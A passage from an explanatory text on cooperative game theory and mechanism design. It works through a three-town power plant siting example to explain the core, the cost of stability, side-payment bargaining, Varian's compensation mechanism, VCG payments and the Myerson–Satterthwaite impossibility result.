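The consent requirement is also an assumption. Lazrak and Zhang attribute it to norms of cooperation, and suggest that such norms could develop in a committee that votes on many issues, where any member may be in the minority next time. That seems plausible for a legislature, but less so for three towns deciding on a single power plant. The towns would probably need a contract that a court will enforce.

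### Adding the third option

Lazrak and Zhang study only two options, but the argument for (5) extends to the towns' full problem if an option needs two first-place votes, no town can cut a payment without consent, and nobody has promised money at a rival option. Each pair of towns must then have at least as much in total at A as it could share at N or B. The most that towns 2 and 3 could share at either alternative is 14, at B. The most for towns 1 and 2 is 12, also at B, and the most for towns 1 and 3 is 8, at N.

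Town 1 must therefore leave its neighbours with 14 at A, so it pays at least 8 and keeps at most 6. It paid 2 when N was the only coalition that could overturn the choice. If it pays exactly 8, town 2 can end up with anything from 6 to 12 and town 3 with the rest of the 14. Both (6, 10, 4) and (6, 6, 8) are in this range. Under some rules (6, 6, 8) would be overturned, because town 2 values B at 10. Majority voting protects it because town 2 needs town 3's vote to switch to B, and town 3 already has 8.

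### When a majority can drop the others

Without consent, a majority can keep the plant at A and stop paying the town whose vote it does not need. Cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve by acting together, typically analyses this using the *core*. Let v(C) be the most that the members of a group C can secure in total, whatever the others do. A division of everyone's total is in the core if the members of every group C together get at least v(C). Otherwise, some group can do better by acting on its own.

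What a group can secure depends on the rules. Under consensus, one or two towns can only enforce the default, which is worth 4 to each town, so every acceptable division is in the core. Under majority rule, two towns can do whatever they like.

| Group | Towns choose between N and A | Towns choose among N, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Towns 1 and 2 | 17 (plant at A) | 17 (plant at A) |
| Towns 1 and 3 | 17 (plant at A) | 17 (plant at A) |
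| Towns 2 and 3 | 8 (no plant) | 14 (plant at B) |
| All three | 20 (plant at A) | 20 (plant at A) |

Adding up what the three pairs must get counts each town twice, so the three towns together need at least half the sum. With N and A, they need (17 + 17 + 8)/2 = 21 but have only 20, so the core is empty even with two options.

A sequence of offers shows the instability. At (12, 5, 3), town 1 pays 2 to town 2. Town 1 can drop town 2 and pay 1.5 to town 3 instead, which makes the payoffs (12.5, 3, 4.5). Towns 2 and 3 then have 7.5 between them, but having no plant is worth 8 to them. Town 2 promises 0.75 to town 3 if nobody builds, and the payoffs at N are (4, 3.25, 4.75). Town 1 has now lost its plant and can make a new offer to either neighbour. With B among the options the gap widens, because the towns would need (17 + 17 + 14)/2 = 24.

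This calculation is a case of the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. Each group gets a weight of zero or more, so that for each participant the weights of the groups containing them add up to 1. A group's weight can be read as the share of time its members spend in it. The core is non-empty exactly when no such set of weights makes the weighted sum of the v(C) larger than the total for everyone together. Here each pair has a weight of 1/2, so each town spends half its time in each of its two pairs. The weighted sum is then larger than the total for the three towns together, so the core is empty.

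### The outside money needed to keep everyone in

If the core is empty, no budget-balanced payments will satisfy every group. In *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009) suppose that an outside party, such as a government, offers the participants a sum if they all stay together. The *cost of stability* is the smallest sum that lets them divide the enlarged total so that no group wants to leave.

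The cost is 1 million when the towns choose between N and A. The only division of 21 that satisfies every pair is (13, 4, 4), which results if town 1 compensates one neighbour and the government compensates the other. When B is available, the cost is 4 million and the division is (10, 7, 7). Town 1 and the government would then each pay 4 million to raise both neighbours from 3 to 7.

Bachrach and colleagues show how to find the cost in general. The smallest total that satisfies every group is the solution of a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, and it equals the largest weighted sum of the kind in the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. The weights therefore determine both whether the core is empty and the size of the gap.

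In the simplest example, three people divide a prize of 1 by majority vote. Any two of them can take the whole prize, so a stable division must give every pair at least 1. This requires a total of at least 1.5, and paying 0.5 to each person is enough. The cost of stability is therefore 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. More generally, if n people divide a prize and any q of them can take it, with q more than half of n, the cost is (n/q − 1) times the prize. For five people, it is 2/3 of the prize if three votes are enough, 1/4 if four are needed, and nothing if all five are needed.

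Under simple majority rule, the cost approaches the whole prize as the number of people grows. Bachrach and colleagues prove that the cost never exceeds the whole prize in games where a group's earnings depend only on its size and two separate groups never earn more apart than together. Suppose everyone receives twice an equal share of the total, so the cost equals the total. A group whose size fits into the population k times, but not k + 1 times, can earn at most 1/k of the total. It contains at least 1/(k + 1) of the people, so it receives at least 2/(k + 1) of the total, which is never less than 1/k.

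The cost can be higher if it matters who is in a group, and not only how many. Bachrach and colleagues' bound is then √n − 1 times the whole group's total. Their argument starts from the weights that give the largest sum. Merging two groups that have positive weights and no members in common doesn't reduce the sum, so we can assume that every two groups with positive weights overlap. If one of these groups has at most √n members, every other one contains at least one of those members. The weights at each member add up to at most 1, so all the weights together are at most √n. If every group has more than √n members, the weights total less than √n, because counting each group's weight once for each of its members gives at most n. No group earns more than the whole, so the sum is at most √n times the whole group's total.

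A committee of seven comes fairly close to this bound. Suppose seven trios can each take the prize, where every two trios share exactly one member and every member belongs to three trios. Each trio must receive at least the whole prize, which is 1. Adding up the seven trios' payments counts every member three times, so the committee needs at least 7/3 in total. The cost of stability is therefore 4/3 of the prize, compared with a bound of about 1.65 for seven people.

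No outside money is needed if at least one member is indispensable, meaning that no group can win without them. But then the only stable divisions give the whole prize to the indispensable members. Suppose town 1 could claim a government grant with either of its two neighbours, but the neighbours could not claim it without town 1. In the only core division, town 1 would get the whole grant, because any payment to one neighbour would give the other a reason to offer its vote for less.

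In weighted voting, where some members have more votes than others, calculating the exact cost can be very slow. Bachrach and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a given sum is enough is computationally hard when the weights are large numbers, although one can approximate the cost as closely as one likes in reasonable time.

The same figures also measure how expensive breaking away must be for a division to be stable. *Coalition Games on Interaction Graphs* (2015) defines the *relative cost of stability* as the smallest stable total divided by what the whole group can earn. For the towns, this ratio is 21/20 = 1.05 without B and 24/20 = 1.2 with B. The paper relates it to a relaxed form of the core, in which a group leaves only if it could earn more than a certain multiple of its present payoff. The ratio is the smallest multiple that makes some division stable.

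For the towns with all three options, scaling (10, 7, 7) down to a total of 20 gives about (8.33, 5.83, 5.83). Towns 2 and 3 have 11.67 between them and could get 14 from a plant at B, which is 1.2 times as much. Each of the other pairs has 14.17 and could get 17, also 1.2 times as much. So this division would hold without outside money if a pair that broke away would lose at least a sixth of its takings, for example to legal costs or delay. In the three-person majority the multiple is 1.5, so a breakaway pair would have to lose at least a third of the prize.

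## Will participants offer the right payments of their own accord?

The towns could build the plant at A on several sets of terms, some of them stable, but someone has to propose one. Economists who follow Coase usually expect someone to, because those who gain from a good decision can pay the losers and still come out ahead.

Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, found that participants who make their own offers may miss the best outcome even when everyone knows everyone's values, offers are public and binding, and bargaining costs nothing. This is because each person uses offers to improve their own position.

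### A game in which both sides can pay

The towns make a single decision together, but in Jackson and Wilkie's model each player chooses an action, and the actions together determine everyone's payoffs. Before acting, the players simultaneously announce what they will pay one another. A promise may depend on what anyone does, including the person who makes it.

In their main example, two players can each contribute one unit of a public good at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3, so each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2 if both contribute. If only one contributes, that player gets 4 − 5 = −1 and the other gets 4. Without offers, each player does better by not contributing, whatever the other does, so neither contributes and they forgo a total of 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

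When both contribute, either player could gain 2 by stopping, but the other would lose 3. So each would pay the other 2 to contribute. The table lists the payoffs without offers, with these two offers, and after a change that player 1 can then make.

| Who contributes | No offers | Each pays 2 for the other's contribution | Player 1 changes its offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (1.8, 2.2) |
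| Only player 1 | (−1, 4) | (1, 2) | (−0.1, 3.1) |
| Only player 2 | (4, −1) | (2, 1) | (2.9, 0.1) |
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

With both offers in place, contributing is at least as good as not contributing, whatever the other player does. The two payments cancel, and each player gets 2.

But player 1 can do better. Suppose that player 2's offer stands, and that player 1 instead promises player 2 a payment of 1.1 for every unit that *either* of them contributes. If player 1 contributes, it receives 2 and pays 1.1, which leaves it with 0.9. Not contributing saves it 2 if player 2 contributes and 1 if player 2 does not, so player 2 can predict that player 1 will not contribute. Contributing alone costs player 2 only 1 compared with doing nothing, and player 1 pays 1.1 for it, so player 2 contributes.

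Player 1 ends up with 2.9 instead of 2, and the total falls from 4 to 3. By making its own contribution unattractive, player 1 has reduced the payment needed to get player 2 to contribute from 2 to just over 1.

### When offers lead to the best outcome

Jackson and Wilkie define a player's *solo payoff* as the most that player could secure if nobody else could make offers. If an offer leaves several equilibria, they assume the one that is worst for the player. In the contribution game the solo payoff is 3, because a player can buy the other's contribution for just over 1 and enjoy a unit worth 4.

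One can prove that, with two players, non-random offers can support an outcome only if it gives each player at least their solo payoff, which is what they would get if they alone could make offers. Otherwise, a player can cancel the other's offers by promising the same sums back, and then add the offers they would have made alone. In a game where each solo payoff is 3 and the highest total payoff is 4, no pair of non-random offers can sustain mutual contribution, because the solo payoffs add up to 6. In the remaining equilibria, the players choose their offers at random, and the result is inefficient.

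The condition depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. Suppose each player gets 3 if both contribute and 1 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player gets 0 and the other gets 4. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, and the solo payoff is still 3. But each player now gets 3 from mutual contribution, so neither gains by changing its offers.

Coase's expectation also holds when only one side's action affects the other, as when a steel mill pollutes a laundry. The laundry pays the mill to cut its output, and the mill has nothing to gain by making offers of its own. For two rival firms, the result depends on how they compete. Firms that set prices can use offers to support a monopoly price. With firms that choose quantities, each could secure at least 80 per cent of the monopoly profit by making offers alone, so no division of that profit satisfies both. (In this case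 the failure is good for consumers.)

Offers can even undermine an efficient equilibrium. In one of Jackson and Wilkie's games, an efficient equilibrium that gives each player 2 does not survive, because each player's solo payoff is 3. Geffner and colleagues show how this can happen in a version of chicken. If player 1 swerves and player 2 drives straight on, the payoffs are (1, 2), which is the best total. The reverse gives (2, 0), two swerves give (0, 0), and a collision gives (−10, −10). Player 1 promises to pay player 2 a sum of 20 if player 1 swerves while player 2 drives straight on. Player 1 is now better off driving straight on whatever player 2 does, so player 2 has to swerve. Player 1 gets 2 instead of 1, the total falls from 3 to 2, and player 1 never pays the 20.

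With three or more players, undoing someone else's commitment is harder. Suppose player 1 promises to pay each of the others 100 if player 1 fails to contribute. A single other player can cancel this commitment by promising the 100 back, but if there are two others, either one would have to hand back 200 after receiving only 100. Jackson and Wilkie prove that with three or more players every Nash equilibrium of the original game survives, and that offers can support any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as one of those equilibria. Two players can get the same benefit by having a third party with no stake in the game hold a bond.

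This makes the best outcome possible but not certain, because bad equilibria remain. The result also assumes that players change their offers one at a time. If all the others act together, they can cancel a player's commitment at no net cost. Much of the two-player difficulty therefore returns when an arrangement must withstand coalitions.

Jackson and Wilkie thought that taking turns to make offers would change little, because each player could still respond to the other's last offer. *Alternate contracts for side payments* concludes, a little more optimistically, that with two players, alternating offers preserve more efficient outcomes of a certain type than simultaneous offers do.

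### Contracts that everyone must accept

The players could sign one contract instead of making separate offers. *Efficiency in strategic form games*, by Li and Schweinzer, studies contracts that apply a single redistribution rule to every outcome. A randomly chosen player proposes the rule, and if anyone rejects it, the players play the original game.

In the contribution game, splitting the total equally is enough. Each player gets 2 if both contribute, 1.5 if one does and nothing if neither does, so each does best to contribute. The reason is the same as for equal shares among the towns. Jackson and Wilkie note that further offers cannot undo such a contract. But an equal split can leave a player who starts in a much stronger position worse off than in the original game, and that player will reject it. Li and Schweinzer therefore allow unequal shares, which depend on how much each player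 could get by departing from the agreed actions.

A contract of this kind requires everyone to take part. According to Li and Schweinzer, Ellingsen and Paltseva found that contracts both sides must accept lead to efficiency if the players have to take part in the contracting, but may not if they can stay out. One way to deal with this is to make the contract void unless everyone signs. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) gives such contracts for a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and shows that signing is a dominant strategy. A player's signature has an effect only if everyone else has signed, in which case it brings the contract into force.

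### Letting each side set the other's price

In *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities when Agents are Well-Informed*, Varian (1994) proposed a two-stage procedure called the compensation mechanism. Suppose a factory earns 12x − x² from producing x units, and each unit does damage worth 4 to a neighbour. Left alone, the factory produces 6 units and earns 36, while the neighbour loses 24, for a combined total of 12. The combined total is highest at 4 units, where the factory earns 32 and the neighbour loses 16, for a total of 16.

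1. The factory and the neighbour each announce a price per unit.
2. The factory chooses its output. It pays the price that the *neighbour* announced, plus a fine that grows with the gap between the two announcements. The neighbour receives the price that the *factory* announced.

The factory avoids the fine by announcing the same price as the neighbour. If that price were above 4, the neighbour would make money on every unit and would announce a lower price to encourage production. If it were below 4, the neighbour would lose money on every unit and would announce a higher one. Both therefore announce 4, and the factory produces 4 units and pays 16, which exactly covers the damage.

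Varian shows that the mechanism leads to efficient outcomes in many problems of this kind, including the provision of public goods. The participants have to know how much they benefit or harm one another, although he adds that the mechanism also works with naive participants who adjust their announcements step by step. An authority has to enforce the payments, and it may need its own money because the payments balance only when the announcements agree. If the factory announced 5 and the neighbour 3, the neighbour would be owed 2 more per unit than the factory paid, before any fine.

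The authority would also have to compel the factory to take part, unless the law already made it liable. The factory earns 16 under the mechanism but 36 if it can pollute freely. In that case, a fixed payment of 20 to 24 from the neighbour would make the arrangement acceptable to both.

### One sets the prices, the other chooses

Echenique and Núñez (2022) removed the need for outside money in *Price & Choose*. They use the rule from the two sisters example, in which one person sets prices that sum to zero across the options and the other picks an option and pays its price. The budget balances even when somebody makes a mistake.

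In the earlier two-city example, site A is worth 8 to city 1 and 2 to city 2, and site B is worth 2 and 4. If city 1 sets the prices, it asks for −1 at A and 1 at B, which gives city 2 a payoff of 3 at either site. City 1 cannot reduce city 2's payoff below 3, because the prices add up to zero. City 2's payoffs at the two sites therefore always add up to 6, and it can choose the better one. City 1 gets 7 from A and 3 from B, so it wants A. If city 2 were inclined to pick B, city 1 could get it to choose A by lowering the price of A very slightly.

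In general, the chooser gets the average of its values over all the options. The price setter gets the rest and therefore wants the option with the highest total value. Echenique and Núñez prove that every equilibrium selects such an option, and that every such option results from some equilibrium. This still holds if the players make small errors and the chooser picks whichever of its nearly best options is worst for the other side. If money is not worth the same to everyone, the procedure still leads to a Pareto-optimal option.

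Each city does better if it moves first and sets the prices. The payoffs are (7, 3) when city 1 sets them and would be (5, 5) if city 2 did. Echenique and Núñez therefore let the players bid for the first move, and the winner pays its bid to the others. Here the winning bid is 1, and the payoffs are (6, 4) whichever city wins.

With more people, each sets prices for the next in line, the last one chooses, and everyone then pays the person before them. If the towns moved in numerical order, the plant would go to A. Town 1 would get 10.67, and towns 2 and 3 would get their averages over N, A and B, which are 5.67 and 3.67. Town 3 gets 4 with no plant, so it would refuse to take part if it could. The averages also depend on which options are listed. Adding a site worth nothing to anyone would cut town 3's payoff to 2.75 and raise town 1's to 13.

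The procedure therefore suits people who have already bound themselves to a decision, such as the divorcing couple in Echenique and Núñez's example, who bring their dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator does not need to know what the options are worth to them, but the participants must know each other's values. The procedure therefore does not cover values that only their owner knows.

### Small promises over many rounds

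Geffner and colleagues still let participants make any kind of offer, but limit how much anyone can promise at once. Each round of their procedure has two steps.

1. Every player makes binding, public promises. At any one outcome, a player can promise at most a fixed amount δ in total. The money can go to other players, or the player can promise to destroy it.
2. Everyone votes on whether to continue. If anyone objects, the promising ends, and they play the game with all the promises made so far.

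In one example, two players can each keep an old plan or move to a new one. If both keep the old plan, they get nothing. If only one moves, each loses 2. If both move, the payoffs are (10, −3), which is the highest total, but player 2 needs compensation.

With a single round and no cap, player 1 would not offer much. Once player 1 is moving, player 2 loses 2 by staying behind, so a promise of 1 is enough to make moving just as good. Player 2 would end up with −2 either way, which is worse than if nobody could make promises.

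Now suppose that the cap is 1. In each of six rounds, player 1 promises player 2 one more unit if both move. The payoffs from moving together go through these steps:

(9, −2), (8, −1), (7, 0), (6, 1), (5, 2), (4, 3).

They then stop making promises, and both move. If either of them departs from the schedule, the promises end and both keep the old plan, which gives them nothing. One round of promises cannot undermine this threat, because anyone who moves alone loses 2 and nobody can promise more than 1 in a round.

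The threat is less convincing towards the end. After the fourth round, player 2 would get 1 from moving. If player 1 then refused to promise any more and they kept the old plan, player 2 would lose that 1 and player 1 would lose its 6. Keeping the old plan is still an equilibrium, so the argument is formally correct, but the two players might well agree to overlook the missing payments.

The main theorem starts from a Nash equilibrium of the original game. For some small enough cap, the procedure can lead to any division of the highest total that gives each player more than that equilibrium does. The equilibrium must be *non-degenerate*, which roughly means that small changes in the payoffs leave a similar equilibrium in place. Geffner and colleagues give a game in which this condition fails. Two players get 5 each in equilibrium, where each is indifferent between two actions. However small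 the cap, player 1 can break the tie with its first promises, end the promising, and leave an equilibrium that gives it at least 9 and player 2 only 2.

The method also solves the problem in the contribution game. Suppose the cap is 0.5 and each player promises in each of four rounds to destroy another 0.5 if it alone fails to contribute. After four rounds, a lone non-contributor gets 2 instead of 4, which is no better than contributing. Throughout the rounds, if the other player does not contribute, contributing gives −1 and not contributing gives 0. A promise of 0.5 cannot close that gap, so the players can always fall back on not contributing if someone departs from the plan. If both follow the plan, nobody destroys any money, although the transfers at the rejected outcomes no longer sum to zero.

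The procedure requires players who know one another's payoffs and a court or other body that can enforce many small promises. The number of rounds grows as the cap shrinks. The theorem does not determine which division of the gain the players will settle on. Geffner and colleagues suggest naming a default in advance, such as an equal split, that applies if the players do not agree on another.

### Payments between players who are learning

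Liu and colleagues' arrangement requires less knowledge. A recipient who departs from a prescribed strategy forfeits the money. Each player must receive at least as much as it would gain by departing from the strategy, and must pay any group no more than it would lose if that group departed in the most harmful way.

In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6 and mutual defection gives each 0.2, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets nothing. If each promises the other 0.4 for cooperating, both tests hold, because a defector gains 0.4 and the other player loses 0.6. With unrestricted offers, Jackson and Wilkie's condition would exclude mutual cooperation. Either player could defect and pay the other just over 0.2 to keep cooperating, which gives a solo payoff of 0.8.

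Liu and colleagues prove that such payments can support the best outcome in every *polymatrix game*, in which a player's payoff is the sum of separate two-player interactions. They also give a rule by which players can learn the payments during repeated play. After each round, a player pays each neighbour its payoff from their interaction minus the lowest payoff the neighbour could have left it with. Each player then shifts towards the actions that have earned it the most, including payments received.

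In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator pays 0.6 to a partner who also cooperates and nothing to one who defects. The partner therefore gets 1.2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. A defector pays 0.8 to a partner who cooperates, so the partner gets 0.8 from cooperating and 0.2 from defecting. The partner does better by cooperating in both cases, because the payment gives each player a reason to care about the other's payoff as much as its own. A player needs to know only its own payoffs and what its neighbours did.

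Learning under the rule is slow, since halving the error takes about 64 times as many rounds at the rate Liu and colleagues prove. It may also stop at a point where small changes no longer raise the total but a large one would. The proof assumes that everyone makes the prescribed payments while learning is under way.

The equilibrium is also weaker than a Nash equilibrium of the whole process. No player gains by only withdrawing a payment or only changing an action, but a player might gain by doing both. Liu and colleagues prove that in some two-player games no payments of this kind can make the best outcome a full equilibrium. They propose a mediator with legal powers, who offers each player a payment and a strategy as a single binding package. With a mediator, payments that sum to zero can support the best outcome in any finite game. For this to work, players must expect that if they decline,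 the others will hold them to the lowest payoff they can, although the others might not want to carry out that threat.

### Paying for actions or for the decision

Player 1's trick in the contribution game depended on making a payment conditional on its own action. Suppose that the players could pay only for each other's contributions, as in the earlier matching schemes that Jackson and Wilkie criticise. If player 1 then cut its offer from 2 to 1.1, it would still receive 2 for contributing, so contributing would still be at least as good for it as not contributing. Player 2 would expect player 1 to contribute and would gain by not contributing itself. Player 1 would end up with 1 instead of 2, so it would have no reason to cut its offer.

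When a group makes a single decision, payments can depend on the decision alone. Kavner assumes this, as do Lazrak and Zhang, who find that promises payable only if a reform passes are enough for a committee to reach efficiency. To see what the restriction achieves, suppose a version of the two cities' problem in which a site wins only if both cities vote for it, and otherwise neither city gets anything.

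If promises can depend on votes, city 1 can promise to pay city 2 100 if city 1 votes for B. City 1 will then certainly vote for A, and city 2 does best to vote for A too, because it gets 2 rather than nothing. City 1 gets 8. City 2 can do the same with B and get 4. These solo payoffs add up to 12, but the better site is worth only 10 in total, so by Jackson and Wilkie's theorem no definite offers will support that site.

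If promises depend only on which site wins, neither city can bind its own vote in this way. City 1 can promise city 2 a payment of 2 if A wins, which makes the payoffs (6, 4). If it promised less, city 2 would honestly vote for B, and neither site would win. If city 2 held out for more, it would get nothing. The arrangement is stable as long as the cities vote honestly.

Tying payments to votes does no harm when there is only one alternative to fall back on. Suppose towns 1 and 2 were choosing between no plant and a plant at A. Town 1 could secure 13 by paying town 2 its loss of 1, and town 2 could secure 4 by voting against the plant. These add up to 17, exactly the total the two towns get from the plant. Problems arise when each side can steer the group towards a different outcome.

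Tying payments to results is not always enough when one side knows something the other does not. Geffner (2026), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, studies an adviser who learns the true situation and a decision-maker who has to act on the advice. Before the adviser learns the situation, they can promise payments that depend on the situation and on the decision-maker's action, such as a refund for a faulty product or a tip for a successful repair.

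In one example, an adviser and a decision-maker face two equally likely situations. In the first, the usual action gives each of them 4 and the alternative gives them nothing. In the second, the usual action gives the adviser 4 and the decision-maker nothing, while the alternative gives the decision-maker 2 and the adviser nothing. Without promises, the decision-maker always takes the usual action, and the average total is 6, the best possible. If both make promises at the same time, there is an equilibrium in which each promises to destroy money if the decision-maker takes the usual action in the second situation, 5 for the adviser and 12 for the decision-maker. The adviser then recommends the alternative in that situation, and the decision-maker takes it. The average total falls to 5, although nobody destroys any money.

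The order of promises matters. If the adviser commits first, the total is never less than taking the best single action in every situation would give. But sometimes no equilibrium reaches the best total. In another example, the two always disagree about what to do, and following the adviser's preference would give an average total of 3. No equilibrium gives more than 2.5, whether the adviser commits first or both commit at once. If the decision-maker commits first, at least one equilibrium always reaches the best total, but others may be worse than having no promises.

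## What if only each participant knows what they would gain or lose?

Almost all the arrangements so far require everyone to know what each option is worth to each town. If each town knows only its own values, towns 2 and 3 can exaggerate their losses, as in the earlier example where each claimed to lose 6 and nobody built the plant. Town 1 can also understate its gain so that its neighbours ask for less.

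An ideal rule would make it in everyone's interest to report honestly, always choose the option with the highest total value, have transfers that sum to zero, and leave nobody expecting to do worse than at the default. A rule with the last property is *voluntary*, because people would agree to take part even if they could veto the rule.

### Groves payments

In 1973, Theodore Groves found a way to get participants to report their values honestly. The group chooses the option with the highest total reported value, and each participant is paid the total value that the *others* report for it. This payment plus the participant's own value equals the option's total value, so each participant does best when the group chooses the option with the highest total. Reporting honestly leads the group to that option. Honesty is therefore a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it is best whatever the others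 report.

Suppose the three towns choose between no plant (N) and a plant at A, and their gains from A relative to N are (10, −1, −1). If the plant is built, town 1 pays 2 and towns 2 and 3 receive 9 each, so every town ends up with a gain of 8. If town 2 claims to lose 6 instead of 1, the plant still goes ahead and town 2 still receives 9, because its own report is not used to calculate its payment. If it claims to lose more than 9, it stops the plant and forgoes its gain of 8.

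The three payments add up to 16, which somebody outside the group would have to provide. In general, n participants receive n − 1 times the total value. The group can recover some of this money by charging each participant a fee that depends only on the others' reports. Edward Clarke's version sets the fee at the highest total that the others could reach without that participant. The fee is zero for town 1, because its neighbours would do best with no plant. Towns 2 and 3 each pay a fee of 9, which cancels the payment they receive, because the other two towns would still build the plant without them.

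Town 1 therefore pays 2 and its neighbours receive nothing. Under this rule, which economists call the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, each participant pays for the harm that their presence does to the others (Krishna and Perry, 1998, *Efficient Mechanism Design*).

The neighbours still lose 1 each, and the 2 that town 1 pays goes unused. If it were split between the neighbours, they would no longer report their losses honestly. If town 2 claimed to lose 8, town 1 would pay 9 instead of 2, and town 2's half would rise from 1 to 4.5.

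### Why the payments do not balance

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that, in general, no rule can make honesty a dominant strategy, always choose the best option and balance the budget. An example with two people shows why. Suppose a project would benefit one of them, the winner, and harm the other, the loser. Among other possible values, the gain could be 3 or 1 and the loss could be 0 or 2. The group should go ahead whenever the gain exceeds the loss. The surplus is then 3 if the gain is 3 and the loss is 0, and 1 if the gain is 3 and the loss is 2 or the gain is 1 and the loss is 0.

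| | Loss of 0 | Loss of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Gain of 1 | 1 | 0 |

If values can vary continuously, the only efficient rules that make honest reporting a dominant strategy use Groves payments minus fees. The winner's fee can depend only on the loser's loss, and the loser's fee only on the winner's gain. Before fees, each person's payoff equals the whole surplus, so the payments balance only if the two fees always add up to the surplus.

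The cases with surpluses of 3 and 0 together involve four different fees, one for each possible gain and each possible loss. These fees must therefore add up to 3. The two cases with a surplus of 1 involve the same four fees, which would also have to add up to 2, so no set of fees can work in all four cases.

Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism*, showed that any rule that people cannot manipulate produces wasteful outcomes in almost every case. Nath and Sandholm (2016), in *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains*, found that if a budget-balanced rule does not use chance, treats all options alike and makes honesty each participant's best strategy whatever the others do, it must ignore at least one participant's values. That participant, whom they call a sink, receives what the others pay.

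### Someone who does not care

Ignoring a participant's values does no harm if everyone knows that this person does not care which option wins. In Kavner's example with five participants, the alternative changes the values by (−2, 0, −1, −1, 8), so the second participant has no stake. If everybody knows this, only the other four report their values, and the fifth pays the second participant 4, the losers' total loss. Honesty is still dominant because the person who receives the money makes no report, and the transfers now sum to zero. Green and Laffont's theorem does not apply because it assumes that every participant could have any values.

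This neutral person values every option equally before any payment, whereas an indifferent donor's payoffs are equal only after transfers. In the scheme that Kavner's algorithm built for the towns, town 2 would get 8 from a plant at either site, although it values A at 3 and B at 10. If only town 2 knew those values, the group would need its report to choose well, so town 2 could not also absorb the leftover money. Everyone also has to know that the person is neutral, which could be hard to verify, since anyone might claim to be neutral to collect the money.

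A neutral person also doesn't help the losers. In Kavner's example, the payoffs at the alternative become (2, 5, 2, 1, 7), while the default gives (4, 1, 3, 2, 3). The first, third and fourth participants would veto the change because they get more under the default.

### Payments that balance but drive people away

In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, and independently Kenneth Arrow, balanced the budget by relying on a weaker kind of honesty, in which each participant does best to report honestly if the others do too, given shared beliefs about how likely different values are. Each participant receives the value that the others can expect to get, given that participant's report. The others' actual reports don't affect this payment, so they can pay for it in equal shares without changing their own incentives.

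Suppose the winner's gain g and the loser's loss ℓ are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The project goes ahead if g exceeds ℓ.

- A winner who reports g causes the project with probability g, and the average loss is then g/2. The winner therefore pays the loser g²/2.
- A loser who reports ℓ lets the project through with probability 1 − ℓ, and the average gain is then (1 + ℓ)/2. The loser therefore receives (1 − ℓ²)/2.

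In total, the winner pays the loser g²/2 + (1 − ℓ²)/2, whether or not the project goes ahead. If the winner reports r instead of g, the part of their expected payoff that depends on the report is rg − r²/2, which is highest when the report is truthful (r = g). A similar calculation works for the loser.

The rule fails when people can stay out. The winner expects to gain g² from the project and pay g²/2 + 1/3, for a net of g²/2 − 1/3. That is negative for any gain below about 0.82, so most winners would refuse to take part. The loser expects a net of 1/6 + (1 − ℓ)²/2, so the loser could give up a fixed 1/6 and still be willing to take part, whatever the loss. But a winner with almost no gain would need an extra 1/3 to take part, which leaves the rule 1/6 short.

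### The exact condition

A different choice of payments might seem able to close this gap, but none can. Let S be the highest total value that any option offers, and let d_i be participant i's default payoff. Suppose that participants know only their own values, and that these reveal nothing about anyone else's. A rule with all four properties then exists exactly when

the sum over i of the smallest possible (E[S given i's values] − d_i) ≥ (n − 1) × E[S]. (6)

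Here E[S] is the average of S over all the values people might have, and E[S given i's values] is the average i would calculate knowing only their own values. "Smallest possible" means the smallest over all the values i might have.

The condition comes from Groves payments.

1. With Groves payments, everyone's payoff before fees is S, and the payments cost (n − 1) × S in total.
2. The group charges each participant a fixed fee. Participant i will join if E[S given i's values], minus the fee, is at least d_i. The group cannot see i's values, so the fee has to be low enough for the most reluctant person that i might be. The highest workable fee is therefore the smallest possible difference in (6).
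3. The fees cover the payments on average exactly when (6) holds.

The payments must balance every time, not only on average. The group can achieve this by using d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's payments and adding fixed sums chosen so that nobody expects to do worse. We also need to rule out other schemes that collect more. Krishna and Perry prove that, if two honest rules always choose the same options, each participant's expected payoffs under them differ only by a constant. So no efficient rule can take more from the most reluctant people without making them unwilling to take part. Their proof assumes that the possible values form a range with no gaps.

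The winner and the loser both have default payoffs of zero. A winner with gain g expects a surplus of g²/2, and a loser with loss ℓ expects (1 − ℓ)²/2. Both expected surpluses can be as low as zero, so the left side of (6) is zero. The right side is the average surplus, 1/6, so outside money must cover an expected shortfall of 1/6.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, first proved this for a buyer and a seller. A collective choice poses the same problem, because the loser is selling consent to the winner. Segal and Whinston, in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, showed that with two people and a fixed default, the subsidy equals the entire expected gain from bargaining if each person might have values that make the default the best choice whatever the other's values are.

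Adding a neutral person does not help here, because it raises both sides of (6) by E[S] and leaves the shortfall unchanged. Someone with no stake can take leftover money but will not agree to cover an expected loss.

The impossibility depends on the range of gains overlapping the range of losses. If everyone knows that the gain is between 8 and 12 and the loss between 0 and 3, a fixed payment of 5 suits both people, and no one has to report anything. Gaps in the ranges can also help. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then makes every worthwhile trade happen. But this stops working if there is even a small chance of values in between.

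### Settling for less than the best choice

Without outside money, the winner and the loser have to miss some worthwhile projects. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that they do best by going ahead only when the gain exceeds the loss by at least 1/4. A bargaining game studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson achieves this. Both people name a price at the same time, and they go ahead at the average of the two prices if the winner's offer is at least as high as the loser's demand.

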